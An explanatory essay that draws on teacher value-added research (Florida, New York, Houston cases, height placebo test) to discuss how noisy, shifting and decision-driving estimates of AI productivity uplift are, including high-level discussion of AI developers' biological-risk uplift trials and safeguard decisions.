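On average, the tools rated 4 really add 4 and the tools rated 6 really add 6, so there is no forecast bias. A firm that replaced both lower-rated tools with the two higher-rated ones would gain exactly what it expected. But a firm that replaced only B with C would expect to gain 2 cases a week and would instead lose 2. The teams using A and C may have easier cases in ways the adjustment doesn't account for. If the same teams keep the same kind of work, another year of records will contain the same error.

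Estimates for individuals can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manager wants to keep AI licences only for the employees who gain most from them. If one employee takes on the hardest cases whenever she has the tool, her output will hardly rise, so she will seem to gain little. She may then lose her licence even if she gained the most from it.

Moving tools between teams would expose some of these errors. If teams that switch from B to C keep getting slower when the estimates predict they will get faster, the firm has evidence of an error in the estimates for those two tools. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues ran a similar test on teachers, checking whether value-added estimated in one school predicts results in another. The part of the estimates that came from other schools had a coefficient of 0.82, compared with 1.05 for the part from the same school, but chance could explain the gap (p = 0.16).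 They had data on thousands of teachers, whereas a firm with four tools would need to move each one between teams many times before it could distinguish a wrong estimate from ordinary monthly variation.

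## Repeated measurement: how stable are the estimates?

A firm that measures the uplift from an AI tool twice will rarely get the same result. Suppose a coding assistant seems to save programmers 20% of their time in spring and 10% in autumn. The drop may be noise, if the programmers using the assistant happened to get harder tasks in autumn. The benefit may really have halved, perhaps because the developer replaced the model. Or the assistant may work as well as before but add less, because the programmers in the comparison group started using a free chatbot over the summer.

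The right response depends on why the estimates differ. More data reduces noise, but pooling spring and autumn data would hide a real change, and more data won't make two different comparisons measure the same thing. Value-added researchers have had a lot of practice telling these causes apart, because most teachers get a new class, and so a new estimate, every year.

### Florida's mathematics teachers

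McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, studied mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts from 2000–01 to 2004–05. They estimated value-added separately for each year in which a teacher had at least 15 pupils with scores. The correlation between one year's estimates and the next year's ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and from 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, depending on the district and the model. Only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year stayed in it the next year.

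To find out why, they split each estimate into three parts:

estimate for one year = persistent effect + change specific to that year + noise in pupils' scores

The noise comes from luck affecting individual pupils. The year-specific change includes both shocks to the whole class, such as one disruptive pupil, and real changes in how well the teacher taught.

Noise in pupils' scores accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in estimates. Of the rest, persistent effects made up about half in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. Suppose persistent effects account for 30% of the variation, changes specific to a year for another 30% and noise for 40%. Averaging several years leaves the persistent part unchanged and divides the other two by the number of years.

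| Years averaged | Share of variation due to persistent effects |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30/(30 + 70) = 0.30 |
| 2 | 30/(30 + 35) = 0.46 |
| 3 | 30/(30 + 23.3) = 0.56 |
| 10 | 30/(30 + 7) = 0.81 |

McCaffrey and colleagues calculated almost the same shares for elementary teachers, about 0.45 for two years and 0.55 for three. Adding a second year of data helps a lot, and later years help less. Averaging also has a drawback if teachers really do change, because older data then reflect how they used to teach.

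It is harder to establish whether they do change. Teachers' experience, degrees and recent training explained less than 1% of the year-specific variation in elementary schools and 2% to 7% in middle schools. McCaffrey and colleagues still thought that much of this variation reflected real changes in performance, partly because other jobs show similar instability. Textile workers' output in one week correlates at about 0.9 with their output in the next, but only at about 0.55 over longer periods. For salespeople, university staff and baseball players, the correlations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.7, like those for teachers. But a batter's results also depend on luck, so the comparison can't show how much of a teacher's variation is real.

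A stable estimate can also be wrong. If a district ranked teachers by their pupils' raw scores, the ranking would barely change from year to year, because the same teachers tend to get the same kinds of pupils. McCaffrey and colleagues suspected a milder version of this problem in their own results. The model that adjusted for one earlier score gave the most stable estimates, with year-to-year correlations in middle schools about 0.23 higher than in the other models. It was no less noisy than the gain-score model, so they concluded that some of the extra stability came from the same teachers getting the better pupils every year.

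### Different tests

Estimates can also change when the test changes. Florida gave its pupils two mathematics tests, only one of which counted towards official school grades. With the same pupils and models, noise made up about 30% of the variation in teachers' estimates on the test that counted and about 43% on the other. Neither test gave consistently more stable estimates across districts.

In *Different Tests, Different Answers*, John Papay (2011) compared teachers' value-added on three reading tests in a large urban district. The rank correlations between tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. He attributed much of the disagreement to measurement error and to the time of year when pupils took each test. If one test measures gains from spring to spring and another from autumn to autumn, they cover different summers, and what pupils forget over the holidays may raise or lower a teacher's estimate.

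Correlations this low don't necessarily mean that the tests reward different teachers. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates, and their errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between them appears as 0.48. The same can happen in an AI trial that measures both speed and quality. Each person's result on either measure is so noisy that the people whose speed improves most may not seem to be the ones whose quality improves most, even if the two benefits nearly always go together.

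### Teachers' "effects" on height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports the placebo test on pupils' heights that Brookings described. The study used records of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders in New York City, whose schools measured their height every year as part of a fitness assessment. The models predicted a pupil's height from the previous year's height, age, sex, ethnicity and similar facts, and attributed the remaining differences between classes to teachers.

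In a standard model, fourth-grade teachers one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to their pupils' height, or about 0.65 inches. The corresponding figures were 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. Comparing teachers only within the same school lowered the height figure to between 0.16 and 0.17, still far above the true effect of zero.

Bitler and colleagues first checked whether schools were sorting pupils in ways related to height. About 65% of schools appeared to group fourth-graders by earlier mathematics scores, but only 10% appeared to group them by earlier height, and chance alone would produce 5%. A teacher's apparent effect on height in one year also did not predict her effect the next year. The year-to-year correlations ranged from −0.17 to zero, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 in mathematics. If certain teachers had regularly received children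 who were about to grow, the correlations for height should have been positive.

They then measured how much variation chance differences between individual pupils could produce. They shuffled pupils among teachers at random, keeping each teacher's number of pupils the same, and estimated the effects again. Across 499 shuffles, the standard deviation of teachers' apparent effects on height averaged 0.05. Small classes therefore explained some, but not most, of the 0.22.

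The rest came from something that affected a whole class in one year but not the same teacher's class the next year. For example, a school might have measured one class with their shoes on. But careless measurement in New York can't be the whole explanation, because Bitler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a national survey that used trained assessors.

When they used models that separate a teacher's persistent effect from these one-year shocks, the effects on height fell to zero. The effects on mathematics and English remained, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.20. Chetty and colleagues' version, which allows teachers to change over time, still produced small height effects of 0.03 to 0.06, about as large as those from random shuffling.

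The height effects are therefore mainly noise, but of a kind that the usual margins of error leave out. Those margins are calculated as if the 20 pupils in a class were 20 separate pieces of evidence about the teacher, but if something affects all the pupils at once, they are closer to a single piece.

The study gives little reason to think that teachers' effects on test scores are imaginary, because those effects recur from year to year and their apparent effects on height don't. It is a reason to distrust an estimate from a single class. It also weakens the case that the year-specific changes in Florida were changes in teaching, since the height estimates show large year-specific changes that have nothing to do with teaching. It can't rule out a lasting bias in teachers' estimates if students are assigned to teachers in ways related to things that affect test scores but not height, such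 as help at home.

A firm that has given an AI tool to whole offices could run a similar check by estimating each office's "uplift" on an outcome the tool can't affect, such as how long customers take to reply to the first message. If the offices differ almost as much on that outcome as on speed, most of the differences in speed may come from local events that quarter, even if each office handles thousands of cases.

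### How much to shrink a noisy estimate

Researchers can't remove the noise from an estimate they already have, but they can allow for it. If they know how much people or teachers really differ, they can calculate

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

best estimate = average + reliability × (measured result − average)

This is shrinkage. It is the same calculation as regression to the mean, used to correct an estimate instead of to predict a second test score. When several pupils share a shock, the error variance has to include it. Chetty and colleagues give the formula for a teacher whose quality is constant, with n pupils in each of m earlier classes:

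reliability = V(μ) / (V(μ) + (V(θ) + V(ε)/n)/m)

Here V(θ) is the variance of shocks that affect a whole class, and V(ε) is the variance of individual pupils' luck. Adding pupils to each class reduces only V(ε)/n, while adding classes reduces both kinds of noise.

The height study shows what happens when researchers leave out V(θ). Suppose teachers have no effect on height, but the shared shock has a variance of 0.04 and pupils' individual luck has a variance of 0.36. With one class of 20, a model that treats the shock as a teacher effect gives a reliability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36/20) = 0.69, so it keeps 69% of an estimate that it should shrink to zero.

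The formula can also show how much a trial reveals about one person's uplift. Suppose people do 7 tasks with AI and 7 without, and researchers compare the logarithms of their times, in which a difference of 0.1 is roughly a 10% change. People's true uplift varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The time for a single task varies with a standard deviation of 0.8, since some tasks are much longer than others. The error variance of the difference between one person's two averages is

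0.8²/7 + 0.8²/7 = 0.183

and the true variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so

reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.183) = 0.18

If AI makes no difference on average and one person appears to be faster with it by 0.50, the best estimate of that person's true gain is 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09. The measured 39% reduction in time shrinks to about 9%.

| Tasks with AI, and the same number without | Reliability | Best estimate when the raw result is 0.50 |
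| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At two hours a task, the bottom row requires more than 500 hours of work from each person, and the tool would probably change before they finished.

Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes people look more alike than they are. Chetty and colleagues' estimates for elementary mathematics teachers have a standard deviation of 0.116, but they estimate that the teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.163. Someone who gains far more from AI than others do will usually get an estimate that is too low until there is enough data to show the difference.

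### Do some people gain much more than others?

The 7-and-7 example has about as much data per person as METR's late-2025 trial, in which 57 developers completed a little over 800 tasks. If AI had no effect on anyone in a trial of that size, the noise assumed above would still typically make it appear to cut task time by more than 60% for the developer with the best result.

TFD's estimate for the developer who gained most from AI was far lower, at a 25% speed-up. The average was 7%. The 25% deserves more weight than a raw difference mainly because TFD used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much developers differ and shrinks each person's result toward the average in the same step. Applying a reliability of 0.18 to the 25% would give about 11%, but this would shrink the estimate a second time.

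The 25% still depends on how well the model estimated the true differences between developers, which are hard to estimate from about 14 tasks each. If those differences were close to zero, the best estimate for every developer would be close to 7%. Without an estimate of the uncertainty, TFD's analysis can't establish that this developer really gained more than the others.

Researchers can show that people differ in how much they gain from AI without being able to say who gains most. *ComplLLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with several kinds of AI-generated signals. With one kind, the benefit varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.46 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.67). Suppose these signals raise a typical person's accuracy from 60% to 70%. Someone whose benefit was one standard deviation above average would reach 79%, and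 someone one standard deviation below would stay at about 60%. The interval is well above zero, so people very probably did differ. With another kind of signal, the estimated standard deviation was 0.13 and the interval started at 0.01, so everyone may have benefited about equally.

It is easier to compare groups. The researchers behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) designed their experiment to measure how AI changes the gap between people with more and less education. They randomly assign access to an AI assistant within both groups and estimate an equation of the form

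result = β₀ + β₁ × High + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (High × AI) + e

"High" is 1 for people with more education and "AI" is 1 for people with access. AI's effect is β₂ for people with less education and β₂ + β₃ for people with more, so β₃ is how much AI changes the gap between them. In the example with 14 tasks per person, individual results have a standard deviation of 0.47. But with 200 people in each group, the difference in average uplift between the groups has a standard error of 0.047. Researchers could therefore detect a difference of 0.15 between the groups while still having very little idea which individuals gained most.

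*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies in several kinds of work, concludes that AI's effects vary with people's starting efficiency, the task and the setting. For example, AI tools that write up medical appointments mainly save time for doctors who were slow at documentation. If researchers identify slow doctors from the same time records they use as the baseline, regression to the mean could exaggerate those doctors' time savings.

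The review also notes that the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond gained more from AI on relatively rare problems. An agent's uplift therefore depends on the problems she gets. If she moves from common problems to rare ones, she may seem to have become better at using AI even though neither she nor the tool has changed.

### Recent classes predict better than old ones

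Chetty and colleagues had nearly two decades of data linking pupils to teachers, so they could see how quickly an estimate goes out of date. In elementary mathematics, the results of a teacher's classes one year apart had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation dropped to 0.25 for classes seven years apart and fell little further after that. The researchers concluded that part of a teacher's quality lasts and part drifts over time.

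The best forecast therefore gives recent classes more weight. If we know only that a teacher's class scored 0.20 above prediction, the forecast is 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.086 for the following year, but only 0.05 for seven years later.

McCaffrey and colleagues had also looked for drift, and found that models without it generally fitted their data as well or better. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because McCaffrey and colleagues had only five years of estimates, and drift is slow enough that it would be hard to see over that period.

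An old estimate of AI uplift is more likely to be too low than too high, because AI models generally improve. Chetty and colleagues assume that average teacher quality stays constant, so an old estimate for a teacher is as likely to be too low as too high. Shrinking a new AI model's result towards the average for older models would introduce the same downward bias. Suppose older models saved people 5% of their time on average, a trial of a new one finds 20%, and the trial's reliability is 0.5. Shrinking towards 5% gives 12.5%. If the trend across earlier releases predicted 15% for the new model, shrinking towards that prediction would give 17.5%. Shrinking towards the trend is more sensible, but it requires several comparable trials of earlier models, which few fields have.

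### When the model changes before the results appear

Paskov and colleagues classify changes to a model during a trial as the difficulty most specific to AI. Some of the remedies their interviewees proposed depend on developers, who could guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, or let researchers use old versions in a secure environment.

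Testing a fixed model version makes the result easier to interpret but more dated by the time it is published. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR. The trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it about eight months later. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time.) At that rate, time horizons would have roughly quadrupled between the start of the trial and its publication.

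That doesn't mean uplift quadrupled. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the models do them alone, while Active Site's novices had to handle cells and pipettes themselves. But the null result on the trial's main outcome is weak evidence about the models available when it was published.

The researcher writing for METR suggests running large trials about every six months and relying on faster benchmark tests in between. Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and at METR's rate even six months allows more than one and a half doublings.

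The researcher also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models come out. This would produce a series of estimates, like a teacher's yearly results. As long as people who join in the same month are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, each comparison is between people who worked at the same time.

If the trials in such a series were small, it would still be hard to tell progress from noise. Suppose one trial finds an uplift of 10 percentage points and another finds 18 six months later, each with a standard error of 5. The difference is 8 points with a standard error of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1, so chance could easily explain it. If both trials had four times as many people, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.5, and an increase of 8 points would be fairly clear.

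Even a clear increase might not come from a better model, because people also learn to use AI better. About 40% of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. If next year's novices routinely upload photographs, they could gain more from the same model.

The comparison group changes as well. If researchers keep updating what the control group may use, they can miss a large total change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If they never update it, the trial eventually compares AI with a way of working that nobody uses. Keeping some tasks and one control condition the same in every trial, and adding a second control condition that is kept up to date, would help separate these changes. A trial that also gave some of the new participants last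 year's model could measure how much of the increase was due to better users.

### What lasts after the teacher or the AI is gone

An estimate made while people have a tool may not predict what they can do later without it. Rothstein found in North Carolina that teachers' effects fade quickly once pupils move on, and that they don't all fade by the same proportion. Teachers' effects after one year had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with their effects after two, so many of the teachers who raised scores most by the end of the year were not the ones whose pupils were furthest ahead a year later. The reason may be that some teachers prepared pupils for that spring's test while others taught them something they needed in the next grade.

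AI tools may differ in the same way. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than pupils without AI, but grades 17% lower than those pupils when they took an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help, instead of simply answering, raised practice grades even more and largely avoided the drop in exam grades.

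Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a more encouraging result among customer-support agents. When the AI assistant went down, agents who had been using it still handled conversations faster than before they got it, especially if they had tended to follow its suggestions. These agents kept seeing good replies to the same kinds of question and had to decide whether to send them, whereas the Turkish pupils could get through their practice by copying answers to problems they had not understood. Both studies used older models, but people can learn from a tool or depend on it whatever its version.

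Trials could measure both effects by ending with a test that everyone takes without AI. Suppose the group with AI scores 80 during the trial and the group without it scores 60, then on the final test the AI group scores 55 and the other group scores 60 again. Uplift is 20 points while people have the tool, but they score 5 points below the other group when they lose it. An employer who will always provide the tool may care mostly about the 20-point gain, while a school should care about the 5-point loss.

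The distinction also affects how safely a developer can release a model before a long trial finishes. The researcher writing for METR argues that releasing first may be tolerable if the developer keeps control of the model, because the developer can then tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a serious risk. Tighter safeguards would stop the model from giving further help, but would not remove any laboratory skills that people had already learned from it.

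## What happens when the estimates drive decisions

An error that hardly matters for one decision can be serious for another. A school district that uses value-added to choose a hundred teachers for a bonus can accept some mistakes if the teachers it picks are better on average than the rest. But when a district uses value-added to decide which teachers to dismiss, a teacher who loses her job by mistake is harmed even if the district's choices are good on average.

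AI developers usually face the second kind of decision. They decide separately for each model whether to release it and with what safeguards, and being right about other models doesn't make up for a mistake about one.

### Selecting many teachers and dismissing one

Suppose a district replaces the lowest-rated tenth of its mathematics teachers with average ones. Suppose also that ratings and true effects both follow bell curves, and that a teacher whose true effect is one standard deviation higher raises pupils' scores by 0.14 standard deviations, as Chetty and colleagues estimated. How much pupils' scores rise then depends on how closely the ratings correlate with the true effects.

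| Correlation of ratings with true effects | Gain in the affected pupils' scores | Replaced teachers who were better than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 23% |
| 0.63 (reliability of 0.4) | 0.16 | 9% |
| 1 (perfect ratings) | 0.25 | 0% |

With a reliability of 0.4, the affected pupils gain nearly two-thirds of what perfect ratings would give them. But about one in eleven of the teachers who lose their jobs is better than average. Shrinkage wouldn't prevent these dismissals, because it doesn't change the ranking when every teacher has the same amount of data.

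A defender of value-added can reply that the district has to decide somehow. Without value-added it would rely on principals' opinions, lesson observations or seniority, which also lead to mistakes. A list of value-added's errors doesn't show that another method would make fewer. For example, if principals' opinions had a correlation of 0.40 with true effects (an invented figure), using them alone would remove more than twice as many good teachers as using value-added, and would help pupils less.

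The calculation favors selection by assuming that the district can hire average teachers to fill vacancies and that ratings stay as accurate once people's jobs depend on them.

### How often ratings misclassify teachers

Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated how often a rating system based on test-score gains would make errors in the upper elementary grades. The error rate for comparing one teacher with the average was about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. The corresponding overall rates of false positives and false negatives were 10% and 20%. Overall rates are probably lower because many teachers are far enough from the dividing line to be easy to classify.

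Even with a low rate of false positives, a district can flag more teachers by mistake than correctly. Suppose 50 of a district's 1,000 teachers are seriously weak, and its system flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. It flags 40 weak teachers and 95 others, so about 70% of the teachers it flags are flagged by mistake. That may be acceptable if flagged teachers get an extra classroom visit, but not if they are dismissed.

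The *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (American Statistical Association, 2014) advised districts always to report the precision of the estimates and the assumptions behind them. It warned that standard errors are large even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. It also warned that more years of data don't help a teacher if the model consistently undervalues those who teach similar pupils. It was more positive about comparing the average value-added of teachers from different training programmes, because averaging over many teachers gives more stable results.

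Two of the association's figures are easy to misread. Most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. The association itself pointed out that this doesn't mean teachers have little effect. Chetty and colleagues' 0.14 standard deviations is only 2% of the variation (0.14²), but a better teacher raises a whole class's scores by that much. The association also noted that teachers' value-added generally has a correlation below 0.5 with the gains of classes later assigned to them at random. But both measures are noisy, and if each had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation would be 0.4 even without any bias.

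The American Statistical Association endorsed "wise use" of data and statistical models, but opponents of value-added often cite its statement as if it rejected any use in accountability. The Albert Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes that reading. The American Educational Research Association cautioned more directly against using value-added for high-stakes decisions about educators.

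### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Houston's school district began rating teachers with a value-added system called EVAAS in 2011–12. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district added low value-added scores to its official reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract, set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The court also reported that between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left in each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14.

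To place teachers in categories, the district used an index:

index = teacher's estimated effect / standard error of the estimate

A teacher with an index of −2 or lower was rated "ineffective". If the standard error captured all the noise, an exactly average teacher would score that low about 2% of the time. That would rise to 9% if the real noise were 1.5 times as large as the standard error because of shocks to whole classes, like those Bitler and colleagues found in their study of pupils' heights.

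The index also reflects how much data there is about a teacher, not just how weak she is. A teacher whose pupils fall 1 point short gets −1.25 if the standard error is 0.8 and −2.5 if it is 0.4. Only the second score counts as "ineffective", although the estimated effect is the same.

The teachers' union sued in 2014. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let the union go forward with one of its claims, which was that the district denied teachers due process because they could not check their scores. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the computer code than a teacher would. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other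 teachers' results.

Smith rejected the union's other claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments "use blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". Federal courts had already dismissed similar challenges in Florida and Tennessee. One of the Tennessee judges reasoned that 68% confidence in a rating was enough, since a civil trial needs only 51%. In Houston, Rothstein, one of the union's experts, agreed under questioning that there was fairly good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' effects on test scores.

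The two sides settled that October, so no trial decided whether Houston had violated teachers' rights. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using EVAAS. The AFT, the national teachers' union, describes the agreement as a restriction on the use of value-added measures.

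### From 14 points to 1 in New York

Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island, scored 14 out of 20 on New York's measure of pupil growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year. Her rating fell from "Effective" to "Ineffective", and she had no way to appeal within the system. In *Matter of Lederman v King*, McDonough (2016) annulled the second rating as arbitrary and capricious.

Part of Lederman's argument was weak. She pointed out that her pupils met the state's standards at about twice the average rate, but pupils can score far above average and still grow less than expected. The state replied that it was measuring growth, and that 26 of her 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere.

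Her argument about the limits of the test was stronger. One of her pupils had a near-perfect record in third grade, and the state's model predicted a fourth-grade mathematics score of 399. The pupil answered 64 of 66 questions correctly but scored 377, for a growth score of 27 out of 100. In a class with many strong pupils, a few wrong answers like these can lower the teacher's rating.

McDonough also objected that the state always put 7% of teachers in the bottom category, however well pupils did statewide. The state couldn't explain why Lederman's score fell from 14 to 1. The next year she was rated "Effective" again, which suggests that something about one class, or luck, had caused much of the drop.

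Education Week (2016) reported that this seemed to be the first time a court had sided with a teacher over evaluation methods, but called the ruling narrow. McDonough annulled one rating but declined to judge the whole system because the state had already suspended it for four years. New York used growth percentiles instead of value-added in the strict sense. Growth percentiles compare each pupil's progress with that of pupils who had similar earlier scores, and they have much the same statistical problems as value-added.

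### How Anthropic uses uplift evidence

Anthropic has published several decisions that rest partly on uplift. In 2025, it ran a controlled trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people drafted a plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, participants had up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

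With 8 to 10 people in each group, such a trial can't measure uplift precisely. If individual scores varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, a measured gain of 25 points could reflect a true gain of anywhere from about 5 to 45. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded from this trial and other tests that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that called for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them. Under that rule, uncertainty about uplift favours stricter safeguards. If Anthropic had instead required proof of danger before adding them, the trial's imprecision would have made a release without them more likely.

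By 2026 the harder question was whether models could help experts create new weapons, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 that June, it judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but described this as a "much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The most recent of these decisions is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Experts in biology and chemistry developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found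 the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0.

Anthropic also reported an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. Anthropic took this as evidence that generalists using the model can largely make up for their lack of expertise.

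Everyone in the exercise worked with the model, so the results can't show how much of the gap the model closed. These invented scores show two possibilities.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the model | 80 | 76 |
| Without it, if the model closes the gap | 75 | 40 |
| Without it, if the gap was always small | 77 | 73 |

Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, which favours the middle row. But they had to imagine working without it, as Anthropic's staff did when estimating their own productivity.

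Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, mainly because it rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. But Anthropic kept the restrictions on advanced biology that it had applied to Mythos 5, so a small error that put the model on the wrong side of the threshold would have changed little. In Houston, by contrast, a teacher's category could depend on a hundredth of a point.

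Outsiders can't fully check these judgments. The account of the crop exercise omits the teams' scores and the number of graders. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that leaves out important details of its methods for safety reasons. One of their interviewees complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan. The good reasons for withholding a plan for a biological weapon don't apply to the number of participants or the time allowed.

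### What a null result rules out

A trial that finds no significant effect may provide good evidence that the effect is small, or it may have had too few participants to tell. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. If AI doubled that to 13.2%, the true difference would be 6.6 percentage points. With 77 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of about 7.9 points. The trial would detect the doubling only if chance raised the observed difference to that level, which would happen about 39% of the time.

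| True completion rate with AI | Chance of a significant result | Chance of a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.6% (no effect) | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 19% | 81% |
| 13.2% | 39% | 61% |
| 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 30% | 99% | 1% |

The right-hand column shows that a null result is strong evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should, after a null result, lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.95) = 39%. The same calculation for a rise to 30% lowers its probability from 50% to about 1%.

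Whether 39% is low enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a real doubling would do ten times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of a doubling is above 1/11, or about 9%. A developer in that position should keep them after the null result.

A stricter test makes a null result even less informative. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which protects readers from believing in benefits that don't exist. With a one-sided test at that level, this trial would detect a doubling only 11% of the time. They also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval, which is more useful for a safety decision than reporting only whether the effect is significant.

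Researchers can use the interval to answer the safety question by first deciding the largest uplift they could accept, then checking whether the upper end of the interval is below it. In Active Site's trial, only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, far too few to be consistent with the 27% that experts had forecast. But with so few completions in either group, the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. If AI had no effect, a trial would need about 240 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

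Even a precise null result applies only to what the trial tested. A person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on routes researchers did not study.

### Large trials alongside faster tests

Writing for METR in February 2026, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argued for running large trials twice a year, with benchmark tests in between. His argument rests largely on timing. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Benchmarks can be run in that time, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a high score no longer shows whether a novice could do the work. Each large trial would help check what the benchmark scores mean for real people.

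The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 350 people per group needed for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would cost about $8.7 million. The actual cost should be lower, because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and adding another AI model is easy once the participants are in place. The Virology Capabilities Test, a leading benchmark, cost an estimated $0.4 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models soon score too high for it to be informative, so a benchmark's cost per useful year is closer to a trial's than it first seems. Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a bigger obstacle than money.

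The main objection is that these trials mostly test people who are new to the tools. Righetti accepts that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The interviewee who warned about unstudied routes to harm also distinguished how well people can use a model now from how well they could use it after several years of practice, which people often confuse. If novices gain 5 points in their first two months and 15 after a year, an accurate eight-week trial can still mislead someone deciding whether to release a model permanently.

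Recruiting experienced users as a separate group would help, as would training people for longer before the trial starts, but neither would show what future tools will add. Trials could also overstate the risk, and Righetti says nobody yet knows which error is larger. Expert teams would be even harder to study, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

Because trial results arrive late, Righetti advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would trigger them. Filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes some downsides of acting early, which arise because dangerous and beneficial requests are often hard to tell apart.

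### Pressure on the people who produce the numbers

Measures can become less accurate when people's jobs depend on them. Suppose one teacher raises test scores by 5 points through learning, while another raises them by 4 through learning and 2 by drilling pupils on the format of the test. The second teacher gets the higher rating. The American Statistical Association pointed out that the experiments supporting value-added took place in districts where little depended on the ratings, so they don't show how well value-added would work for deciding dismissals or pay.

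The association warned that high stakes could lead teachers to spend more time on test preparation, avoid schools where good scores seemed harder to get, and help each other less, but it said the actual effect on teachers was unknown. Rothstein's finding that teachers' effects fade quickly is consistent with teaching to the test, but it has other possible explanations.

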